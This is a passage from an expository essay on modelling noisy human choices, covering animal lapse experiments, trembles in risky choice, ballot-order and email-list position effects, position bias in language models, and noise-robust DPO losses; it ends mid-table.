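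This explanation and inattention predict different errors when the reward on the right changes. If a rat errs on 10% of the most obvious high-rate trials, and its choices stay equally sensitive to value, multiplying the right-hand reward by 1.5 should reduce the error rate on those trials to 3.6%, and dividing the reward by 1.5 should raise the error rate to 19%. Errors on low-rate trials should not change in either case, because a rat that recognises a low rate expects nothing from the right-hand port. A distracted rat doesn't know what the stimulus was, so it should favour the more rewarding side on every kind of trial.

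Pisupati and colleagues changed the reward on the right in this way, with three rats in each experiment. Lapses on high-rate trials fell when the reward increased and rose when it decreased, while lapses on low-rate trials did not change. With five rats, they instead rewarded wrong choices on high-rate trials half the time, and again only the lapses on those trials increased. On occasional "sure bet" trials, a light showed which port held the water. The rats chose the wrong port at most about 1% of the time, whatever the size of the rewards, so clumsiness does not explain their lapses. The same objection applies here as to catch trials, that the light may rouse a distracted animal, but distraction would not explain why changing the reward affected lapses only on high-rate trials.

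Only part of this applies to people. A rat has to learn the rule and the rewards over thousands of trials, so it has reasons to explore that a person who has read the instructions does not. But people do explore when they use a recommender system. If a reader clicks on an unfamiliar paper to find out whether they like the topic, a noise model will wrongly count the click as a mistake if the system predicted a different choice. The experiments also suggest that λ could depend on the stakes. A rate estimated from paid volunteers may not hold for people who gain nothing by answering carefully, and a designer who wants fewer random answers might do better to raise the stakes than to correct for the noise afterwards.

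### Lapses that cluster in time

The symmetric model also assumes that errors are independent from one question to the next. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood and colleagues (2022) used a hidden Markov model to analyse data from experiments on mice and people. Such a model assumes that the subject is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own way of choosing, and moves between them with certain probabilities. The mice had one "engaged" state, in which their choices depended heavily on the stimulus, and several biased states, in which they often made errors. A state typically lasted tens to hundreds of trials, and the mice often changed state several times in a session.

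Errors from the biased states come in runs, and within a run most are towards the same side. When researchers average over the whole session, these errors look like lapses at a constant rate. A later analysis of 123 mice, *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025), fits four states, two engaged and two disengaged with strong biases. In its model, the mouse's recent choices, the side of the stimulus and the rewards all affect when the mouse changes state.

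The previous trial may influence even a fully engaged animal's choice. Pisupati and colleagues found that rats lapsed less on high-rate trials after a rewarded choice of the right-hand port and more after an unrewarded one. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (2024) argues from simulations and rat data that a bias from earlier trials can affect how an animal adds up the evidence, and so produce errors that look like lapses.

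Repeating questions is the usual way to reduce noise, but it works less well when random answers are clustered. Suppose a person answers 10% of two-option questions at random. If these answers are scattered independently, the chance of getting the same question wrong three times in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If the person is instead fully attentive for 90% of the session and guesses throughout the rest, and the three repetitions come close together, the chance is 10% of 0.5³, or one in 80. A system that assumes independence will therefore underestimate the chance of three wrong answers by a factor of 100.

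But a system that accounts for the clustering can learn more than the symmetric channel allows. An answer with a 5% error rate carries at most 0.71 bits by the capacity formula. If the system could identify the inattentive stretch and ignore it, the remaining answers would carry one bit each, for an average of 0.90 bits across all answers. Catch questions spread through a session would help, since several failures close together suggest that the person has stopped paying attention. Ashwood and colleagues' data on people make it plausible that human attention also comes in stretches, although the evidence for biased states this long is most detailed for mice.

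### Trembles in choices between gambles

Economists cannot check a preference between gambles against a physical fact, so they often ask the same question twice. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people are consistent in about 75–85% of risky choices on average. If each person had a fixed preference and reported the opposite with a constant probability ε, two answers would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Consistency of 75–85% would then mean an error rate of 8–15%, equivalent to answering at random 16–29% of the time, far above the lapse rate of trained adults in perception experiments.

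Economists call a slip that occurs at a constant rate a tremble. *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Harless and Camerer, 1994) used trembles to compare theories of choice under risk. Each theory allows some patterns of choice across several pairs of gambles and forbids others. People's answers always include some forbidden patterns, so testing a theory requires an account of errors.

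For example, suppose a theory implies that people who prefer the safer gamble in one pair also prefer it in another. With a tremble rate of 10%, someone who prefers the safer gamble in both pairs will answer safe–risky 9% of the time and risky–safe 9% of the time. The same is true of someone who prefers the riskier gamble in both. Whatever the mix of people, the two patterns that the theory rules out should be equally common. If one is much more common than the other, trembles can't explain the difference, and it counts as evidence against the theory. Earlier tests had mostly counted how many answers fitted a theory and ignored which patterns the remaining answers formed.

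Harless and Camerer applied this method to 23 data sets with several thousand choices. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, did poorly when the two gambles in a pair had different possible outcomes and better when they had the same ones.

The argument depends on the tremble rate being the same for both pairs. Suppose that a person slightly prefers the safer gamble in the first pair and strongly prefers it in the second, and that their error rates are 30% and 5%. They will answer risky–safe 28.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.95) and safe–risky 3.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.05). Their preferences obey the theory, but a researcher who assumes constant trembles will conclude that they break it. A preference learner with the wrong noise model can similarly mistake a pattern in the errors for a preference.

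### When one gamble is plainly better

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared three explanations of inconsistent choices. The first is the constant tremble. The second adds a random amount to the difference in value between the gambles, which is value-dependent noise like the logit. The third is the random preference model, in which people make no errors, but their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next and they choose the gamble that suits their current attitude.

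Pairs in which one gamble is plainly better help to distinguish these explanations. Anyone who likes money should prefer a 51% chance of $20 to a 50% chance of $20, however cautious they are. Economists say the better gamble dominates the other. The models predict different rates at which people will choose the worse gamble, or change their answer when neither gamble is plainly better.

| Pair of gambles | Constant tremble | Value-dependent noise | Random preference |
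|---|---|---|---|
| Close in value, neither dominates | Same rate as every other pair | Often | Often |
| Far apart in value | Same rate as every other pair | Rarely | Rarely |
| Close in value, one dominates | Same rate as every other pair | Often | Never |

When dominance is easy to see, people seldom choose the worse gamble. A constant tremble on its own has trouble explaining this, because the error rate of 8–15% required to explain inconsistency in other choices would also apply here. Value-dependent noise has trouble too, because a one-point difference in the chance of winning barely changes expected utility. Chen and Liu's model, which adds a Gumbel disturbance to the expected utility of each gamble, would predict something close to a coin flip. They note that the Gumbel distribution allows for more aberrant behaviour than the bell curve does, but that doesn't explain why people make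 so few errors when the choice is easy.

The random preference model has the opposite problem, since it does not allow anyone to choose a dominated gamble. Adding a small tremble solves this, and researchers can then estimate the tremble rate almost directly from how often people choose dominated gambles, just as they estimate a lapse rate from catch trials. The method also shares the weaknesses of catch trials, since it works only if people notice the dominance, and they may take more care over such an easy pair than over a difficult one.

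Loomes and colleagues estimated combinations of these models on data from two samples of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices. The best-fitting model combined a tremble, which is a constant-rate error, with random preferences, which make some choices much more variable than others. It also used a theory of value in which people weight probabilities unevenly. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, so a rate estimated from someone's first few answers may be too high for later ones, at least until they get tired.

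### Deliberate variation and indecision

All these models treat changes of answer as unintentional. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, examined whether people sometimes change their answers on purpose. They repeated some questions about lotteries at long intervals, as earlier experiments had done. They also asked some questions several times in a row, and told people beforehand.

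In both cases, a large majority gave different answers to the same question, mostly when neither lottery was plainly better. Forgetting or a slow change of taste can hardly explain a reversal between two consecutive questions that the person knows are identical. One possible motive is hedging. If the experimenter pays out on one answer selected at random, a person who chooses lottery A twice and lottery B once has a two-thirds chance of getting A, and some people may prefer this mixture to either lottery alone.

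Such a person has no single intended choice, so asking again and taking the majority answer won't help. Fitting a symmetric channel to evenly divided answers would give α = 0, implying that the answers carry no information about what the person wants, although they consistently show that the person wants a mixture. This is a serious objection to the channel as a model of choice, but how much it matters in practice depends on the setting. People have little reason to hedge when labelling an obvious pair, and for a system that recommends only one paper, it may not matter whether a reader is indifferent between two or enjoys alternating between them.

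People who can't decide may also prefer to say so. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues ran an online survey that asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive an organ. Some participants could express indecision, while others had to choose. The study compares several explanations for indecision. The options may be too similar in value, neither may be good enough, or each may be better than the other in some respect.

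These explanations imply different errors when people have to choose. If similarity is the cause, random answers will concentrate on close pairs, and a system can treat each random answer as evidence that the two values are nearly equal. If neither option is good enough, or if the person faces a hard moral conflict, random answers may also occur when the options are far apart on the system's scale. Under a logit model, these answers would imply a small difference in value, while the symmetric channel would spread them over questions that the person found easy. Researchers can identify the questions that produce random answers only by letting people decline to choose.

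### Close choices and a constant rate

Agranov and Ortoleva's results support Pallone and colleagues' explanation that people answer randomly because they often have no strong opinion. But this explanation is also a reason to reject the formula, because it conflicts with a constant error rate. The results make that conflict clearer, since people mostly changed their answers when neither option was plainly better.

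Suppose a person answers 100 two-option questions. On 80 of them they have a clear preference and always choose it, and on the other 20 they don't care and pick at random. About 10 answers will go against whatever slight preference they have, so a symmetric channel with λ = 0.2 predicts the total number of errors correctly. But it treats every answer as nine-to-one evidence for the chosen option. That is too weak for the 80 clear questions, where the answers are always correct, and far too strong for the other 20, where the answers contain no information. A system that seeks out unpredictable answers will ask more and more of the questions that the person answers at random.

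Lapses and trembles better justify a constant error rate, because a person may press the wrong key or look away on any question. But these errors seem to be rare in attentive adults, and they can't account for the inconsistency in choices between gambles, most of which comes from indifference. They do explain why some errors remain even when the choice is easy.

A mixture of logit choice and constant random answers accommodates both:

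P(answer = x) = (1 − λ) × exp(γu(x)) / Σ exp(γu(y)) + λ/m

Christiano and colleagues used this combined model, which is Bak and Pillow's model with a flat distribution of lapses. The logit term accounts for indifference between close options, and the constant term accounts for lapses on easy choices.

The experiments support the general form of this mixture better than its details. A curve with a cap fitted the rats' choices much better than a curve without one, and the best model of choices between gambles included a tremble. But when May and Solomon refitted human contrast judgements, half of the estimated lapse terms were practically zero, so the extra term may be unnecessary for some people in some tasks. Loomes and colleagues got their best fit by combining the tremble with random preferences instead of added noise, a difference that matters when one option dominates another but is only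 slightly better. For most of the rats, a λ that varied with the type of trial fitted better than a single λ.

Fitting the mixture also requires both close and easy questions. Close questions provide most of the information about γ, but only easy ones can separate λ from it, as the unstable slopes in May and Solomon's fits show. A system that always asks the most informative question will ask few easy ones, so it will collect little evidence about how often people answer at random. Using one question in 20 for an obvious choice would reduce the information it could collect about preferences by at most 5%. Over 200 questions, this gives only 10 catch questions per person, which is too few to estimate an individual's λ with any precision. With 100 people, however, there would be 1,000 answers from which to estimate the group's average rate.

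## Experiments on order in long lists and short sets

Pallone and colleagues expect the order of the options to matter in long lists but not in small sets. Testing this requires lists whose order is unrelated to the quality of the options or the tastes of the people choosing. Click counts from ordinary lists can't isolate the effect of position, because whoever makes a list usually puts the best options near the top. The first search result, for example, gets the most clicks partly because it is the most relevant.

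### Why the order has to be random

*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example of what can happen otherwise, in which people choose a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the menu doesn't change anyone's chance of choosing a dog, but three quarters of the dog people see the menu with the fish, compared with a quarter of the cat people. Dogs therefore get 70% of the choices when there is a fish and 50% when there isn't, and an analyst who doesn't know who saw which menu will conclude that fish make dogs more attractive.

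The arithmetic in the example about which options people see also applies to the order of the options. If a site puts dogs first for three quarters of the dog people and a quarter of the cat people, dogs get 70% of the choices when they come first and 50% when they come second. This looks like a position effect of 20 percentage points, although nobody pays attention to position.

Recommender systems routinely create this problem because they arrange options to suit the user. In hotel bookings, Tomlinson and colleagues found that many users see hotels that already match their preferences and then pick the cheapest, so a model fitted to the bookings overestimates how much people care about price. An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to choices from menus that the person was unlikely to see, but this requires a record of the information about the person that determined the menu.

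When candidates are listed alphabetically, the effect of a name's position is hard to separate from the effect of its initial. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, reviewed 24 earlier studies of ballots and found that 18 had not compared voters who saw different orders. Most of the 18 found that candidates did better near the top, but the names were usually in alphabetical order, and people tend to like their own initials. In the Columbus telephone book, surnames from the first half of the alphabet filled 655 pages and the rest filled 374, so a candidate called Adams might beat one called Young even if Young were listed first.

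### Two names on a ballot

Some American states rotate the order of names on their ballots, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Miller and Krosnick analysed 118 contests from the 1992 elections in Ohio's three largest counties. Each county put its precincts in a fixed sequence and moved the top name to the bottom from one precinct to the next. In a two-candidate contest, each name therefore came first in every other precinct.

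Because the rotation was not random, Miller and Krosnick checked whether precincts with different orders differed in size, registration or turnout, and, in one county, in census characteristics such as income and education. Only 7 of the 855 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone could have produced about 43. The rotation seems to have balanced the groups at least as well as random assignment would have.

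Order had a statistically significant effect in 57 of the 118 contests. In contests between two candidates, 95% of the significant effects favoured the first name. On average, these candidates' share of the vote was 2.7 percentage points higher when they were listed first than second, and the largest difference was 5.0 points.

These averages overstate the typical effect because they exclude contests where it was too small to detect. Three quarters of the non-significant results still favoured the first name, by an average of 1.1 points. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, cite a study of North Dakota elections in which the effect averaged 1.2 points in two-candidate contests. The typical effect for two names therefore seems to be one to three points.

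Order can matter even with only two options, but it doesn't always. In the four Ohio contests for the US House of Representatives with two candidates, the differences ranged from 0.02 to 1.7 points, and none was significant. In two state Supreme Court contests that also had two candidates each, the candidate listed first gained 5.0 points in Franklin County, which includes the state capital.

The same two court contests produced gains of 2.9 and 4.0 points in Hamilton County and 1.8 and 0.6 points in Cuyahoga County. Miller and Krosnick found larger effects in counties whose voters knew less about politics. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three counties, especially since Franklin County used mechanical and electronic voting booths while the other two used punch cards.

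### The dispute over well-known candidates

Researchers disagree about whether ballot order affects candidates everyone knows. The best-known claim that it does comes from Krosnick, Miller and Tichy, who estimated that George W. Bush gained 9.5 percentage points in California in the 2000 presidential election from being listed first instead of last.

*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) shows that this figure is almost certainly wrong. California officials draw the letters of the alphabet from a lottery container only once per election. The resulting order applies to the first of the state's 80 assembly districts, which the state numbers from north to south. The names then rotate one place in each following district. With seven candidates, that single draw determines which 11 or 12 districts list each candidate first.

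In 2000, the districts where Bush was listed first on the ballot happened to have more registered Republicans than the districts where he was listed last. Voters register before the election, so ballot order can't have affected registration, yet it varied with Bush's position in almost exactly the same way as his vote did. When Ho and Imai compared the districts where he was first with all the others, his gain fell from over nine points to about one and was no longer statistically significant. They also point out that testing seven candidates separately at the 10% level gives a 52% chance of at least one false positive.

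To avoid relying on a single draw, Ho and Imai pooled 473 candidates from 80 contests between 1978 and 2002. They estimated how much a candidate gained from being listed first compared with the average of all other positions.

| Candidates | Gain in general elections (points) | Gain in primaries (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.2 |
| Minor parties | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
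| No party | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The averages for the two major parties in general elections have standard errors of about half a point. They rule out a gain anywhere near nine points but are consistent with a true gain of up to one point.

MacInnis and colleagues object that the California data contained many entry errors and that Ho and Imai should have controlled for party registration in each district. A later analysis with corrected data and this control found that more than 93% of 402 candidates in California general elections did better when listed first. In New Hampshire, MacInnis and colleagues found that the first name did better in 86% of 84 tests. In 2016, being listed first gained Donald Trump 1.7 points and Hillary Clinton 1.5. Miller and Krosnick co-wrote the paper, so they are partly defending their own earlier work.

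The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Counting how many candidates did better when listed first can show that an effect exists, but not that it is large, and the New Hampshire estimates for major candidates are not far above the range consistent with the California averages. Both sides agree that effects are larger in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, so the party label doesn't help voters choose between them.

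Some of the largest estimates come from primaries elsewhere. According to MacInnis and colleagues, the effect averaged 5.3 points in the 2014 Texas primaries and 6.9 points in the 1998 New York City contests where researchers could detect an effect. Democracy Docket's *How Ballot Design Impacts Election Results* describes a study of Texas primaries in which being listed first added one or two points in prominent contests but up to about 10 in others. In California, Ho and Imai calculate that a different order might have changed the winner in as many as 7 of 59 primaries.

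### A weekly list of papers

The closest evidence to the running example of a reader choosing papers comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which emails a list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues studied lists of 7 to 45 papers, averaging about 20.

The papers appeared in the order staff finished checking them. This order was unrelated to signs of quality, such as having a highly cited author, although nobody had deliberately randomised it. It depended on when authors submitted their papers and how long the checks took, so Feenberg and colleagues controlled for both and compared papers only with others in the same email.

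Papers in first place received about 39% more views, 34% more downloads and 31% more citations. The reported figures are 33%, 29% and 27%, but these are coefficients from a model of the logarithm of each count, which understate large increases. The citation estimate is the most surprising, because citing a paper is a considered decision by an expert, but it is also the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 70%.

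Further down the list, each additional place reduced a paper's views and downloads by about 1%. Papers in last place got roughly 18% more views and 25% more downloads than this decline would predict. Papers in second place had no clear advantage beyond the trend.

Feenberg and colleagues use this pattern to compare explanations. If subscribers read every title and opened whatever interested them, order would have no effect. If they worked down the list until they had found enough to read, attention would decline gradually. The sharp drop after the first paper and the rise at the end suggest that many people skim, looking at a few prominent places before they are distracted.

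Some evidence suggests that people also stop when they find something good, as in the cascade model. In weeks when the first paper had a star author, the second paper received about 60% fewer downloads than expected, but a star author came first in only five of the 104 weeks. Subscribers may also read in different ways, which can't be separated using only the total downloads for each paper.

The study probably underestimates the effect of position. About half of the subscribers received only papers on topics they had selected, so the tenth paper on the full list might have been first on theirs. An earlier study of emails from another economics archive, RePEc, also found that papers listed first got more downloads, but Feenberg and colleagues discount that result because those emails normally put the papers expected to be most valuable first.

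In September 2015, the NBER began to randomise the order of papers separately for each announcement. This removes the advantage some papers had over others, although the paper a given reader sees first presumably still benefits.

### Guesses, written lists and spoken lists

The symmetric channel assumes that a person with no idea what to choose is equally likely to pick any option. Miller and Krosnick describe a 1954 experiment that comes close to testing this directly. The experimenter told people to imagine that he had a series of questions in mind and to guess which of the offered answers was correct. There were no questions, so nobody had any basis for choosing, but people still tended to pick the answers at the top of the list. MacInnis and colleagues add that people favour the first option they consider even when they are told to choose at random.

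The same bias appears in other short lists, where people have some basis for choosing. Students are more likely to answer a multiple-choice question correctly if the right answer comes first, and people who taste several drinks, such as four brands of beer, tend to prefer the first.

Miller and Krosnick's explanation is that people usually look for reasons to choose each option they consider. As they work through a list, they get tired and their short-term memory fills up, so they find fewer reasons in favour of the later options. If they can think only of reasons against the options, they find fewer reasons against the later ones, which hurts the first option most and helps the last. The direction of the bias would then depend on whether people like or dislike the options.

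The direction of the bias also depends on whether people read the list or hear it. Experiments with written lists nearly always show a bias towards the first options, while in experiments with spoken lists Miller and Krosnick report "an overwhelming trend" towards the last. A survey organisation that asks some people by telephone and others on paper could therefore find a difference of opinion between the two groups that comes only from how they received the options. For the same reason, a designer can't use position effects measured on a screen to correct answers to questions that a voice assistant reads aloud.

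Eye-tracking studies suggest that reading every option in a short list doesn't prevent the bias either. In these studies of search results, cited by Feenberg and colleagues, people spent the same amount of time on the summaries of the first two results but then paid disproportionate attention to the first.

### Length or lack of information

If length were the main cause of position effects, longer ballots should show larger ones. The results from Franklin County don't follow this pattern.

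| Contest | Names | Gain from being first instead of last (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US House, first contest | 2 | 0.4 |
| President | 8 | Bush 0.3, Clinton 0.5, Perot 0.6 |
| US Senate | 3 | 3.4, 2.3, 3.8 |
| US House, second contest | 3 | 2.9, 2.4, 4.1 |
| Board of Education | 3 | 2.7, 5.1, 5.1 |
| Ohio Supreme Court, two contests | 2 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Chief Justice | 3 | 6.0, 2.0, 6.3 |

Name order has almost no effect on the main candidates in the longest list, for president, but some of its largest effects are in the two-name contests for the Supreme Court. Voters seem to have known more about the candidates in the contests at the top of the table. Across all 118 Ohio contests, Miller and Krosnick found stronger effects when the ballot did not show party affiliations, when newspapers had given the contest little coverage and when no incumbent was running.

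In California's general elections for governor, with five to seven names on the ballot, being listed first gained Democrats 0.2 points and Republicans 1.5, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In general elections for Superintendent of Education, a non-partisan office with only two names on the ballot, the gain was 4.0 points. Ho and Imai caution that this was the only non-partisan office in their data, so they can't tell whether the missing party labels or the office's low profile explains the larger gain.

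The longest list was the ballot for California's 2003 recall election, which had so many candidates to replace the governor that their names ran over several pages. In *Randomization Inference With Natural Experiments*, Ho and Imai found that appearing on the first page had no detectable effect for the major candidates. People who had already decided on a famous candidate apparently looked until they found the name.

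Length may still make some difference. Ho and Imai found that the gain from being listed first generally increased with the number of candidates. They explain this with a model in which reading about each further candidate takes effort, and voters stop when they expect the effort to exceed the benefit. But the longest ballots in their data were for primaries, where party labels are also uninformative, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of uninformative labels.

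In the NBER study, being listed first increased a paper's views by 48% in lists of more than 20 papers and by 34% in shorter ones. The difference is smaller than its standard error, though Feenberg and colleagues see it as some evidence that length matters. Downloads rose by almost the same percentage in both, 44% in the longer lists and 40% in the shorter ones.

The answer also depends on whether we measure a position effect as a percentage-point gain in an option's share of all choices or as a proportional increase in the number of people who choose it. The table gives both, assuming for simplicity that all the options in a list are equally attractive.

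| List | Options | Gain in share (points) | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, two names, significant effects only | 2 | 2.7 | 6% |
| California superintendent, general election | 2 | 4.0 | 8% |
| California superintendent, primary | 4 or 5 | 3.4 | 14% to 18% |
| NBER email, views | about 20 | 1.9 | 39% |

The proportional increase rises steadily with list length, but the gain in share does not. If a few people in every hundred take the top option whatever the list contains, the gain in share will be the same at any length, but the proportional increase will grow because each option in a longer list has fewer other supporters. The table is therefore consistent with people being no more prone to position effects in long lists than in short ones. However, it compares very different people and tasks. For example, NBER subscribers could open several papers, while voters chose one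 candidate.

Neither measure shows a number of options below which order stops mattering. Pallone and colleagues' claim about "small sets" would be safer if it were about sets of familiar options.

### Knowledge and strength of preference

Knowledgeable readers were only slightly less affected by list order than NBER readers as a whole. Among subscribers with academic email addresses, who should on average have more professional interest in the papers, first place increased views by 32%, compared with 40% for everyone in the same model.

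MacInnis and colleagues suggest that name order can also influence very well-informed people, but for a different reason. A voter who has studied two candidates closely may find that their strengths and weaknesses almost cancel out, and the order of the names may then be enough to decide the vote. The researchers cite a study in which about 30% of the electorate had mixed feelings about the major parties. On this account, the effect of order depends on how strongly a person prefers one option to the others, and lack of information is just one common reason for a weak preference.

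The vote totals can help distinguish people who are torn from people who are not paying attention. If a fixed proportion of voters tick the top name without reading it, as in the biased channel described earlier, first place should add the same number of percentage points to every candidate's share in a contest. But in the Franklin County contest for Chief Justice, two candidates gained about six points from being listed first and the third gained two.

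A candidate with almost no support provides an even better test because, as with the wrong answer to a catch question in a perception experiment, few people choose that candidate unless they are answering blindly. John Hagelin received about 0.1% of the vote in California in the 2000 presidential election, and Ho and Imai estimate that he gained 0.06 percentage points from being listed first. Voters who always ticked the top name would have voted for Hagelin wherever he headed the list, so there can't have been many more than six of them in every 10,000 voters. In Franklin County in 1992, the gains of the five minor presidential candidates imply at most about three such voters in 1,000.

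Blind voting on this scale can't explain gains of more than 1.5 points for Trump and Clinton in New Hampshire. If the estimates are right, most of those gains must have come from people who would accept one of the major candidates but not just any name. This fits both the idea that order sways people who are torn between candidates and MacInnis and colleagues' finding that major-party candidates gained more than others in general elections.

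One way to model this is to add a bonus b_j to the value of the option in place j and then apply the logit formula:

P(answer = x, in place j) = exp(γu(x) + b_j) / Σ exp(γu(y) + b_k),

where the sum runs over the options y on offer and k is the place of each. If the bonus raises a candidate's share by 4 points when two candidates are tied, it raises it by only 1.4 points when the candidate has 90% support. Under the biased channel, the gain would be 4 points in both cases.

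But the bonus can't explain everything either. A gain of 1.7 points is an increase of less than 4% for a candidate with nearly half the vote, while Hagelin's gain increased his tiny vote by more than half. If the bonus were the same for everyone, his proportional increase would be at most about twice a major candidate's. A combination works better, with a small constant rate of blind picks that favour the top and a bonus that matters mainly in close choices. The perception and gambling experiments support a mixture of lapses and logit choice with the same structure.

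The format of a question may affect how many undecided people answer it. Voters can leave a contest blank, and many do when they know nothing about it. In the 2004 presidential election in Ohio, the position effect reached four points for both Bush and Kerry among touch-screen voters and was notably smaller with paper ballots and punch cards. MacInnis and colleagues suggest that the screens may have encouraged people to vote in every contest. If so, a "can't say" button would reduce position effects as well as random answers.

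### Position effects in language models

Language models also respond to the order of options. This is separate from how people choose, but it affects anyone who uses a model to choose or compare options on a person's behalf.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and levels of risk. Each model had to answer with a single token (the unit of text these models produce), such as A or B. Before it answers, a model calculates a score for every possible token, and the logit formula turns these scores into probabilities. For models whose internal workings are public, the researchers read the scores directly, which showed how strongly the model favoured an option as well as which one it chose. For the others, they estimated the scores from repeated choices.

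The models behaved consistently in most respects. They rejected investments that were clearly worse, ranked the options without cycles and responded smoothly to small changes in risk and return. They did much worse on a test of whether they gave two labels for the same investment the same probability. Moving an option to another place in the menu could change its score, and so could adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the first two.

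These changes seldom affected which option a model preferred. Buchanan and Foster found that they noticeably affected the models' choices only when the options were nearly equal in value. This follows from the logit formula. Suppose that coming first adds 0.5 to an option's score and that the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, is 1. If two options are otherwise equal, the model chooses a given option 62% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. If that option's score is 5 points higher before the bonus for coming first, the model chooses it 99.6% of the time when it comes first and 98.9% when it comes second.

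A researcher who tests only easy comparisons could therefore conclude that order doesn't affect a model, even though the bias in its scores is as large as on difficult ones. The election results suggest that order may also affect people most when a choice is close. But nobody can read people's underlying scores, so for them the bonus only describes their choices.

### What happens when a learner ignores order

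Suppose a site always shows the same list of more than 20 papers in the same order, and the papers in first and twentieth place are equally appealing. According to the NBER estimates, the first paper will get about 76% more views. A learner that applies the logit formula to these views will estimate that 64% of readers would choose the first paper over the twentieth, when the true figure is 50%. The twentieth paper would have to be about 76% more appealing to get as many views as the first.

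For a pair, the error is much smaller. Suppose a site always puts A above B and preferences are evenly split. If position has the average effect found in the Ohio contests where it was significant, the split will look like 51.4% to 48.6%. With the effect from the Supreme Court contests in Franklin County, it will look like 52.5% to 47.5%. Correcting for symmetric noise makes the error larger, as in the earlier two-paper example. With α = 0.7, the correction turns 52.5% to 47.5% into 53.6% to 46.4%.

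An error of this size is harmless if the aim is to learn which of two very different options people prefer. It matters more when the options are close and their order is related to something else. For example, if people compare answers from two AI systems and the newer system's answer always appears first, a lead of one or two points may be due entirely to position. The Ohio figures are only a rough guide here, because raters who must read both answers differ from voters at the end of a long ballot. Raters might be less affected because they pay more attention, or more affected if the two answers are often almost equally good.

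Small position effects are also easy to miss. If the order is random, people choose the top option 51.4% of the time under the average effect in the significant Ohio contests. Distinguishing this from 50% by two standard errors takes about 5,300 answers. Detecting the larger effect in the Supreme Court contests takes 1,600, and detecting the North Dakota average takes about 29,000. A designer who tests a two-option question on a few hundred people and finds no position effect has ruled out a large effect, but not one of the size typical on ballots.

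## Training experiments with flipped labels

The experiments so far suggest that people occasionally err on any question and err far more often on close ones. A developer who trains an AI system on human comparisons has to build an assumption about such errors into the training loss, the formula that penalises the system when its predictions disagree with the recorded labels. The loss determines how much each label, right or wrong, changes the system. To compare losses, researchers reverse a known share of the labels in a dataset, train a system on the altered data and measure how much worse it performs.

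### The 10% assumption

Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare clips of one to two seconds. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. Some careless answers are likely at that speed. The contractors could mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and the researchers left incomparable pairs out of the data. Undecided contractors therefore didn't have to guess, so the remaining random answers were more likely to be slips, which can happen on any pair.

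Let Δ be the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser. Under the pure logit model, the probability of the label is σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). If 10% of answers are uniformly random, it becomes

P(label) = 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05

The constant term allows for the errors that raters make even on easy pairs. At Δ = −10, the pure logit gives the label a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while the adjusted formula gives 1 in 20. Christiano and colleagues list the adjustment among several changes that helped in early experiments. They assumed the 10% rather than estimating it from the contractors' answers.

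For any flip rate ε, the mixture likelihood of a recorded label is (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε, and the loss is its negative logarithm. Copas applied this likelihood in 1988 to yes-or-no data with recording errors.

### Two corrections for DPO

In DPO, the score difference comes from the language model's own probabilities:

Δ = β × [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

Here w and l are the responses labelled winner and loser, π is the probability that the model gives to a response, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β is a multiplier that the developer sets. The ordinary DPO loss is L(w, l) = −ln σ(Δ), and the loss with the label flipped is L(l, w) = −ln σ(−Δ).

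Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It applies label smoothing to DPO:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a different correction, robust DPO (rDPO):

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the effect of flips on average. Suppose A is the true winner and B the loser. The label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so L(A, B) has weight [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1 in the average loss. The two L(B, A) terms have weights of ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) with opposite signs, so they cancel. The average rDPO loss on flipped data therefore equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean data.

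The formulas for "robust" and "conservative" DPO differ only by a minus sign and a denominator, so they are easy to confuse. The sign of the second term is worth checking when comparing published results, because the two methods have opposite effects.

### How a contradictory label acts on the model

The rate at which the loss falls as Δ rises measures how strongly a label pushes the model towards the labelled winner. The table gives this rate for ε = 0.05. A negative Δ means the label contradicts the model's scores.

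| Δ | Plain loss | Mixture | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
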